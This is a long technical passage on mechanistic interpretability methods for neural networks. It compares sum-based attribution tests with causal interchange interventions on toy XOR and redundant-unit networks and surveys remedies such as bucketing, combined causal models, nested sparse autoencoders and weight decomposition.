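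Other researchers dispute how far such cases are illusions. Researchers can at least check for this case by looking at which neurons the swap changes and whether those neurons vary on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task by itself.

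### Many explanations can pass

Even a genuine alignment may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They first looked for circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour, then for logic gates that describe each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that match it. For a network that computes XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of more than 500 interpretations per circuit. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

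Some of these explanations may be compatible, for instance if one is a coarser version of another, but many assign different roles to the same neuron. XOR has only four inputs, so there is little evidence to distinguish between the explanations. A language task has many more inputs but also vastly more candidate explanations, so the problem may not get easier. Either way, a high IIA for one algorithm is weak evidence against a rival that nobody has tested. Two researchers with conflicting explanations should run the same search for both and look for swaps where the explanations make different predictions.

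IIA also misses some faults. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a program. They also built six pairs of explanations, each with one valid explanation and one with a subtle fault, and IIA detected the fault in two of the six. One reason is that IIA compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in how an explanation describes the steps between input and output.

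Their alternative, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, averages the difference between the two sides of the matching requirement over sampled interventions:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),\; \tau(\text{Solve}(L_i))\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the coarse variables are. It can include intermediate variables, and some of its interventions disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts really are irrelevant, disturbing them should change nothing. This measure caught all six faults, while a version without the disturbances missed two.

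About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems, but rare faults take more to find. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 300 samples. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and its true algorithm was known in advance, so the measure has not yet been shown to work on networks that learned their own solutions. The measure also cannot rule out a contrived map, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

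### Limits on the map

One response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Geiger and colleagues therefore don't want to build linearity into the theory. They treat each way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

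If a map doesn't have to be linear, researchers must weigh its accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled way to do so. The same problem arose earlier with *probes*, classifiers trained to read a property from activations, because a powerful probe can learn the property itself. Researchers tried comparing probes with controls that could only succeed by memorising, and plotting accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on one solution. Both methods can also be used on maps. A particularly useful control is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network, since any IIA it achieves there can't come from what the network learned.

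In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They argue that questions about representation are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On this view, an alignment that fits only the cases used to find it explains little, however well it fits them. This deals convincingly with the maps that failed on new names. It helps less with maps that generalise to similar sentences, unless the researcher decides beforehand how different the new cases must be.

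A coarse model can still be uninformative when the maps are simple. Zennaro and colleagues point out that a model with a single variable that never changes has zero error for any system, because no intervention can produce a mismatch. They suggest also measuring how much of the detailed behaviour one can recover from the coarse model.

Another option is to require each mechanism of the coarse model to correspond to a specific part of the detailed one. Lorenz and Tull (2026) define this stronger kind of constructive abstraction in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. In a network, the step from "subject's number" to "verb form" would need its own identifiable part of the network, and it would not be enough for the two models to give the same results. They leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

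## Comparing the two approaches on small examples

The sum test and the intervention test can give opposite results for the same explanation, even in networks small enough to work out by hand. In one of the two networks below, every total agrees although the explanation is wrong about the neurons. In the other, the causal explanation is correct but the effects don't sum.

### A network that computes XOR

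The XOR network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = n_1 - 2n_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit computes OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), then subtracts to get $y = \text{OR} - \text{AND}$.

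| Inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | OR | AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The claim gives the right output on all four inputs. The locations of the two variables also seem obvious, because $n_1$ is positive exactly when OR is true and $n_2$ is positive exactly when AND is true.

The claim passes the sum test. At input (1, 1), the neurons contribute +2 and −2, which sum to the output of 0. The claim's two terms are +1 and −1, which also sum to 0. The individual numbers differ, but the test checks only their sums.

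An interchange intervention does reveal a problem. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing $n_1$ with its source value of 1 changes the network's output to 1 − 2 = −1. According to the claim, the output should still be 0, because OR is true for both inputs.

There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping $n_1$ gives the predicted output for 10 of them, and so does swapping $n_2$, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 10/16 for either variable. This score overstates how well the claim holds for AND. Under the claim, swapping AND should change the output in six pairs, but the prediction is wrong for all six. The ten successes are swaps that replaced $n_2$ with the value it already had. For OR, the prediction is right for four of the six pairs in which the output should change.

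Larger networks can also match an explanation's predicted outputs without matching its predictions about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audits 50 networks on a task in which one handwritten digit determines which of the others matters. What a network had learned to read could not be determined from its accuracy on the usual images, and the intended explanation mispredicted the results of 52% of interventions that changed at most two variables.

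### The same claim about features

The claim about OR and AND is true of a different pair of units. Let $u = n_1 - n_2$ and $v = n_2$. Then $u$ equals OR and $v$ equals AND on every input, and the activations are

$$(n_1, n_2) = u\,(1, 0) + v\,(1, 1)$$

so $u$ and $v$ are the strengths of two features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Substituting them into the output gives $y = u - v$. Every swap of $u$ or $v$ now gives the predicted output.

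At (1, 1) the features contribute +1 and −1, and the neurons' contributions also sum to 0. The sum test therefore can't show that the claim holds for the features and fails for the neurons, because any two directions that together reproduce the activations would pass it.

A researcher might not find these features with the standard tools. Their directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a rotation, would fail if scored on exact outputs. The only direction whose projection tracks OR is (1, −1), and swapping activations along it changes the output by 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. Searching over all invertible linear maps would solve this.

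A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a different problem because its penalty on total feature strength favours a dictionary with one feature for "exactly one input is 1" and another for "both are 1" over one with OR and AND features. When both inputs are 1, the activation vector is (2, 1). With directions rescaled to length 1, the OR and AND features need strengths of 1 and 1.41 to reproduce it, a total of 2.41. A single feature pointing along (2, 1) needs a strength of only 2.24. AND is never true without OR, which is the condition under which Chanin and colleagues found that a specific feature absorbs a general one.

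| Units | Contributions at (1, 1) | Total | Swaps that match OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | +2 and −2 | 0 | 10/16 for each variable |
| OR and AND features | +1 and −1 | 0 | 16/16 for each variable |
| "Exactly one" and "both" features | 0 and 0 | 0 | 10/16 for each variable |

The neurons and the absorbed features also have claims that fit them perfectly. The neuron $n_1$ counts how many inputs are 1, and the claim that the output is this count minus twice AND passes every swap of the neurons. For the absorbed features, the claim that fits is that the output equals the first feature. More than one explanation can therefore pass both tests, but these three are compatible because they describe the same computation in different coordinates.

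Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms on a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 159 ways to align the algorithms perfectly with the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

Some algorithms cannot pass in the hand-built network. Its hidden layer is identical for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no alignment map, however complicated, can recover the individual value of $a$ from that layer. The theorem from Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that different inputs produce different activations.

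### How the score affects the verdict

The neuron alignment scores 10/16 if a swap must give exactly the predicted number, but 16/16 if the researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "yes" and anything else as "no". The swap that gave −1 instead of 0 then counts as a success, since both outputs count as "no".

Scoring only the final answer is common. Sutter and colleagues compare the network's most likely answer with the algorithm's, and Geiger and colleagues define IIA by translating the network's output into a value of the coarse model before comparing. This is reasonable for a claim about which answer the network gives, but the difference between −1 and 0 matters for a claim about the size of the output or about an internal quantity that later layers use.

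IIA also doesn't measure how wrong a mismatched output is. Suppose an SAE learns the AND feature slightly too small, as (0.9, 0.9), and leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1) at (1, 1). If the researcher swaps the feature and keeps the base run's error, exact scoring gives 10/16 for AND. The neurons had the same score, but their mismatched outputs were off by 1, while the SAE feature's are off by only 0.1.

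The sum test is more informative here. The feature contributions at (1, 1) are now +1 and −0.9, which sum to 0.1, while the neurons still sum to 0. The gap shows that a term is missing and how much it contributes. With yes-or-no scoring, all 16 swaps pass for both variables, so only the sum test would reveal the fault.

### Finding where the claim fails

A single IIA score also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. In the XOR network, every failed swap of a neuron pairs (1, 1) with one of the other three inputs. Any swap among those three works, because $n_1$ equals OR on them. So the claim leaves out a distinction that $n_1$ carries, between one input being 1 and both being 1.

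In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of sorting into a general method. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". When they aligned the final answer with a position partway through the network, IIA was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps mostly worked within each group and failed between them, which suggested adding "A and B" as a variable. A search then found a nearly perfect alignment for it.

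They also trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the groups reflected more than chance in the sample. A sum test could not have suggested the missing variable, because the totals would agree in both groups.

### A network with two backups

The two-backup network has two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Its output is 1 if at least one of them is on:

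$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both on. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. The causal claim "$y$ is $h_1$ or $h_2$" still passes every interchange intervention, so nothing is wrong with the explanation.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the same formula in a toy transformer with two attention heads. None of the three circuit-finding methods it tested identified both heads. An ordinary gradient would not help, because the ReLU receives −1 when both units are on. The ReLU is flat there, so each unit gets a contribution of zero. Any features that describe the same two units would also total zero, so a test comparing the sums at the two levels would pass even though removing both units lowers the output by 1.

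Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the literature on causation in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would have broken even if one of the rocks had missed, yet it seems wrong to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller distinguishes this from cases where a backup becomes important only after the main cause is gone. A researcher can find such a backup by ablating the main cause first, but if two units are equally redundant, single ablations don't show where to start.

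Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated full overdetermination in a large language model, and expected most shared causes to have partly additive effects. The backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fit that expectation. Removing them one at a time had some effect, and removing them together had about twice the sum of those individual effects.

### What reconciliation and Shapley values report

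Reconciliation would treat the mismatch in the two-backup network as an error and spread it across the three estimates. The estimated effect of ablation is 1 for the pair and 0 for each unit, so the gap between the pair's effect and the sum of the units' effects is 1. Least squares moves each estimate by a third of the gap, giving 2/3 for the pair and 1/3 for each unit. No ablation produces an effect of 2/3 or 1/3. The three original numbers were exact, so a noise test would have rejected the adjustment.

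Shapley values give each unit 1/2, because the unit switched on first raises the output by 1, the second adds nothing, and each unit comes first in half of the orders. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives each unit 1/2. These values sum to the joint effect and are a defensible way to share credit, but they are not ablation effects either.

Shapley values are more closely related to reconciliation than they look. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) and *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) both describe them as the solution to a least-squares problem:

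$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\varnothing \subsetneq S \subsetneq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N)$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, and $v(S)$ is again the value of the subset $S$ working alone. The formula gives the contributions whose sums come as close as possible to the measured value of every subset, with their total exactly equal to the value of the full set. MinT also fits sums to measurements, but it can adjust the total, and it weights estimates by how noisy they are.

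In the two-backup network, each unit working alone gives 1, but its Shapley value is 1/2. This misfit of 1/2 can't be removed, because two numbers can't each equal 1 and also sum to 1. Reporting the misfit beside the Shapley values would be useful, since the misfit would be zero if the effects were additive.

### Telling backups from partners

Suppose the network needed both units, with $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. The Shapley values and the contributions from integrated gradients would again be 1/2 for each unit. But ablating one unit would now reduce the output to 0, whereas it has no effect in the two-backup network. Someone who wanted to disable a behaviour by removing one unit therefore could not tell from the contributions whether this would work.

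*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader result about methods that assign credit to a model's inputs, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. For even moderately rich models, these methods can't guarantee better than random guessing about how the model would behave if its inputs changed, unless the user makes strong extra assumptions. Contributions that sum correctly therefore can't replace running the intervention.

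Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tell these cases apart by intervening in both directions. *Noising* puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and *denoising* does the reverse. For two units that are on for the original prompt and off for the altered one, the changes in output are:

| How the units combine | Noise one | Noise both | Denoise one |
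|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: effects sum | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only in an ADDER do the single effects add up to the joint effect. Noising one unit at a time misses the OR, and denoising one at a time misses the AND. Mueller recommends combining noising and denoising, including switching on a unit that would normally be off.

Chen and colleagues applied this to the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They labelled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising did, and ADDER if both did. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a unit almost always came from components with the same function,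 as expected of backups. However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps, so a borderline connection could easily be mislabelled.

Their analysis also explains why two researchers can find different circuits without either being wrong. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, and the search's order or starting point can affect which one it keeps. Searching in both directions gave more stable circuits whose removal hurt task performance more, but they were not noticeably more faithful.

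A unit can be a backup in some pairings but not in others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ablates subsets of ten attention heads involved in IOI in GPT-2 small. One head had the strongest cooperative relationship with one of the others and the strongest redundant relationship with another. A single number for that head would hide this difference, even if the heads' numbers summed correctly.

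### Using both tests

The sum test is a good first check because it takes little compute, and a researcher can fix any fault it finds before running swaps. In the XOR network, it would catch the undersized AND feature. A pass is only weak evidence, so it isn't worth spending long adjusting the numbers until they sum.

Swaps can then test what each unit carries. If the effects of single ablations sum to the joint effect but the swaps fail, as with the XOR neurons, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong units or described them wrongly. If the swaps pass but the effects don't sum, as in the two-backup network, the gap comes from how the units interact. Either test alone would leave these cases much harder to interpret.

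The two tests also need to use matching replacement values. Zeroing $n_1$ at (1, 1) lowers the XOR network's output by 2, while replacing it with its value from (1, 0) lowers it by 1. The difference can be more extreme in practice. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and swapping in activations from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

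The main argument against running both tests everywhere is that interventions take a lot of compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ forward passes. The ten heads in GPT-2 small have 1,024 combinations, and the whole analysis took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The 26 heads of the full IOI circuit would have about 67 million. It makes sense to choose candidates with gradients, then reserve joint interventions for units that seem to have similar functions and for conclusions someone intends to act on.

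| | Sum test and reconciliation | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Every unit at one site or cut, including errors and constants, with the same baseline and gradient at both levels | A coarse causal model, a limited alignment map, and pairs of inputs for which the model predicts a change |
| Detects | Missing terms and mismatched settings, and the size of the gap | Units that don't carry the claimed variable; backups and partners, if it covers combinations and both directions |
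| Misses | What each unit carries, and whether units are backups or partners | The size of an error, if it only counts matches; rival explanations that also pass |
| Costs | Usually two forward passes and one backward pass for all units; reconciliation also needs repeated estimates | A forward pass for every swap, plus the source runs and any search for an alignment; $2^n$ passes for all combinations of $n$ units |
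| Use it to | Check that two descriptions cover the same total, or divide up a total that has to sum | Decide what a unit does, or predict what will happen if someone changes it |

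## Choosing a remedy when levels still conflict

Two explanations may still disagree after a researcher has matched their settings, checked the sums and run the swaps. The researcher can then try the five remedies below, in order. The first ones change what a claim covers and need no new units, and the last is to give up a claim.

| Remedy | When to try it | Main cost | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
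| Narrow the claim | Swaps succeed on some inputs and fail on others | A run for every ordered pair of inputs | A rule picks out new inputs where the claim holds, including swaps where it predicts a change |
| Refine the coarse claim | The failures follow a distinction that the claim leaves out | A new alignment search for each variable | Swaps that used to fail now succeed |
| Change the units | The explanation depends on the dictionary or the random start, or no claim fits the current units | Usually new training | The new units recur in another training run and pass swaps that the old ones failed |
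| Keep both claims | Each passes its tests within its own scope | A less tidy account | The unexplained remainder is small enough for the intended use |
| Reject a claim | Its prediction fails on a fresh intervention | A new experiment for each dispute | The surviving claim also predicts the next intervention |

### Narrowing the claim

If a claim holds for only some inputs, *bucketing* can find them. Li and colleagues use this method to group inputs that pass swaps with each other. They first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap is evidence against the explanation rather than a sign that the network can't do the task. They then treat each remaining input as a point in a graph and link the pairs that pass swaps in both directions.

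If the claim held perfectly for some set of inputs, every pair in the set would have a link. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searched for the largest such set among 1,000 examples. Under that standard, a single failed swap can exclude an input, so Li and colleagues require links between only 98% of pairs, a *density* of 0.98.

Finding the largest such set exactly takes too long, so the method uses a greedy search. The search runs once from each of the ten inputs with the most links. Each run keeps adding the input that leaves the set densest, and stops when any addition would take the density below 0.98. The largest set found becomes a bucket, and the search repeats on the remaining inputs.

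In the logic task, "(A and B) or C", the alignment for the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only about 0.78, and the buckets suggest why. In the main bucket, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer nearly always equaled C, and a site that carries only C would look as if it carried the answer. Such a site would have an IIA of 0.81, which is close to the measured value and supports this explanation. A, B and C are each true half the time, so "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. A swap fails when the source's C is false and "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs, which happens in 0.5 × 0.375, or 19%, of pairs.

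In the other bucket, "A and B" is true, so the answer is always true. Swaps succeed there too, but they are very weak evidence for the claim because it never predicts a change. The claim worth keeping is that the site carries the answer when "A and B" is false.

Li and colleagues also tested a claim about how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves names. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to answer who filled a particular container. According to the claim, the model works out the position of the right statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts had links. The dense bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the claim mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier given only the statement's position could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 90%. One that used sparse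 autoencoder (SAE) features reached 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by checking accuracy at each position, but bucketing revealed it without anyone having to suggest that position mattered.

A high score inside a bucket can also be uninformative. In a test of factual recall, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that encodes the language spoken in a city. They trained the alignment so that a swap would change the model's answer about language but not its answers about country, continent or time zone. IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one dense group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so it would pass even if the swapped activations had nothing to do with language. Narrowing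 the claim to English-speaking cities would leave almost nothing to claim, so the buckets here are a reason to reject the alignment.

Bucketing 512 prompts takes 261,632 swaps, one for each ordered pair, so the method suits short prompts and small samples. Anyone who narrows a claim this way should report the share of inputs the claim still covers and its accuracy on swaps where it predicts a change. Both figures should come from inputs not used to find the bucket.

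### Adding the missing variable

If the buckets differ in some recognisable way, that difference is a candidate for a new variable, as "A and B" was in the logic task. Li and colleagues then repeated the process for "A and B", at a site in layer 5 that matched it only partly. Bucketing split the inputs again, this time by whether A was true. Starting from only the final answer, they recovered the whole calculation in two rounds. The result also ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which no test of outputs could have excluded because it gives the same answer on every input.

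The method refines an existing hypothesis, and most of the hypotheses tested so far have a single variable. When a hypothesis has several interacting variables, small errors in aligning each one may leave no large bucket.

Sometimes no single refinement works, because the network is at different stages of a calculation on different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only their total. In between, partial descriptions such as "it has added the first two" were each right for some inputs and wrong for others.

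Their *combined causal model* assigns each input to one of several partial models, whose variables are then active while those of the other models stay empty. Inputs that no partial model fits go to a trivial model, in which the layer holds the final answer and nothing more. The trivial model always passes and explains nothing, so they define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs that avoid it:

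$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, and a greedy search assigns as many inputs as possible to the partial models without falling below it. On a second task, with 64 Boolean expressions, no single model in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, but one pair covered 75% and another 88%. At a minimum IIA of 80%, single models already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

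These figures are somewhat inflated, because the search assigns inputs to partial models using the same swaps that determine the score, and the assignment doesn't have to follow any rule that a person could state. With enough partial models, a researcher could cover nearly every input and learn very little. Li and colleagues' classifier is a good safeguard because it tests whether one can predict which partial model a new input belongs to, and if nothing can predict this, the combination is only a list of special cases.

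### Grouping features and using subspaces

Sometimes the coarse claim is right but the units are wrong, as with OR and AND in the XOR network. Treating several existing features as one unit is the easiest change, because it requires no training.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, explain why two dictionaries might divide the same family of concepts differently. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are active at once, such as "apple" and "banana". Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a detail of its own, of size $\alpha$, and the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature. Separate features reproduce the activations exactly and cost $\lambda k$. A single shared feature costs only $\lambda$ but loses the details, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is therefore at least as cheap when

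$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. An SAE with a penalty of 0.4 would favour separate features and an SAE with a penalty of 0.6 would favour a shared feature, although both describe the same activations. Comparing the whole family removes this source of disagreement. The formula leaves out dictionaries that mix shared and separate features, which real SAEs often learn.

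Zhang and colleagues also intervened on Pythia-160m. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations in layer 6 raised the logit of the category's name, and subtracting it lowered the logit. But adding the direction of a single member had the same median effect as adding the shared direction. This is evidence that the family as a whole influences the output, but not that one "fruit" feature does.

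Grouping features requires a better criterion than whether they are active together. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that pairing features when one is active only if the other is active often joins unrelated concepts. The proposed model adds a condition on reconstruction to link the paired features more closely.

When a feature disappears after an SAE is retrained, its region of activation space may be a more stable unit. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this happens using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different random starts recovered the other 80 nearly every time, but recovered features from the plane only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this pattern if the unstable features in GPT-2 are different axes for the same region.

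An explanation in terms of such a subspace is more likely to survive retraining, but it is less specific. Swapping a subspace changes everything inside it, so the researcher can't tell which of several concepts mattered. The researcher also has to train several SAEs to find the subspace. Longer training doesn't remove the need for this, because the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

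Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that recurred most often and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. If the question is narrow, a very small dictionary may be enough. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 features. When the researchers retrained it, 93.3% of the features had a match on average.

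Readable labels are a poor test of new units. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can score well on automatic interpretation, but few of their features recur across training runs.

### Training nested dictionaries

If the conflict comes from features splitting or absorbing each other, a *Matryoshka SAE* may help. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this method, which trains several nested dictionaries. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on, and each must reconstruct the activations by itself. Training then favors keeping a general feature such as "starts with S" active on "short", because the smallest dictionary can't use a specific feature that only a larger one contains.

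*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, nesting reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a short post on the method, adds that the language model's loss stayed about the same as with ordinary SAEs. Nesting is therefore worthwhile for anyone who needs broad and narrow features to fit together. It may also require no training, since the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are nested. They cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

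*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting greatly reduces splitting and absorption, but that further methods are needed to reduce redundancy and stabilise what features mean. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. It cut the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, but also lowered explained variance from 89.2% to 87.6%.

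To check that a nested dictionary has resolved a conflict, the researcher should return to the inputs where the old explanations disagreed. For the spelling example, that means ablating the general feature on "short" and seeing whether the model's preference for the correct first letter now drops. A better average absorption score doesn't guarantee that the conflict is resolved on those inputs.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

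SAEs describe the results of a computation. *Parameter decomposition* describes the weights that carry it out, and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Piece $c$ reads the incoming activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. The pieces and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original matrix. Because the pieces come from the whole matrix, one piece can span several attention heads. This helps when explaining heads individually keeps failing because several heads carry out a computation jointly.

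In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into roughly 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 of which mattered at any one token. Their method, VPD, trains a separate network to predict which pieces matter for each input. The pieces that don't matter must be removable in any combination, and training searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. So if two units back each other up, the method can't treat both as unimportant merely because removing either one alone is harmless.

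This condition also bears on coherence between explanations. Suppose the pieces in $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. If the condition holds, the two sets can be combined without spoiling either explanation:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

Without it, a method could use a separate piece for every input and reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the network works. VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

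The condition holds only approximately so far. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original ones (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40 and the predictions bore no resemblance to the originals. Keeping only the pieces marked as important also reduces the model's performance to about what it was after 8–12% of its training.

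Larger models are harder still. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece of the matrix, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method, ASPD, scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. ASPD learns features and weight pieces together and makes each piece active exactly when its feature is, so every unit has a description at both levels.

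ASPD scales better partly because it trains each piece to reproduce the output of its own matrix, without relying on the model's final output. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that its effects were mixed or harmful. The resulting pieces are easier to read and edit, but there is less reason to expect explanations of single inputs to combine. For now, weight decomposition is best suited to small models, or to a single matrix whose explanations conflict.

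### Keeping both claims

If both claims pass their tests and no available experiment favors one over the other, the report can keep both. Component circuits that stay the same across examples and neuron circuits that are specific to a task can both accurately describe the same model. The report should state the scope of each, since "the circuit for addition" is too vague a name for either.

The same applies when the explanations come from different networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the test can't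 distinguish the two networks. On indirect object identification (IOI), the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other, while models within the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other. An account of GPT-2 and a different account of Pythia can therefore both be right.

Keeping both claims is honest only if the researcher also publishes what neither explains. In pythia-1b, removing the layer-13 head and all 18 neurons closes 78% of the gap between the right and wrong verbs, so 22% remains. Depending on the claims, the remainder could also be the share of inputs outside both scopes, the share of swaps that fail to produce a predicted change, or the contribution of an SAE's error term. These measure different things and should not be added together. The acceptable remainder depends on the use. For a study of how models learn grammar, 22% may be fine, but it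 may be too large for someone who needs to be sure that an edit has disabled a behaviour.

### Testing both claims on a fresh intervention

The most demanding check is to let each explanation predict the result of an intervention that nobody used to build either of them:

1. Freeze both explanations, including their units, alignment maps and scopes.
2. Find a new intervention for which they predict different results.
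3. Write down each prediction as a number with a margin of error.
4. Run the intervention on new inputs, along with a control that changes a random set of units of the same type and number.
5. Reject any claim whose prediction misses by more than its margin, unless the control shows that the experiment itself went wrong.

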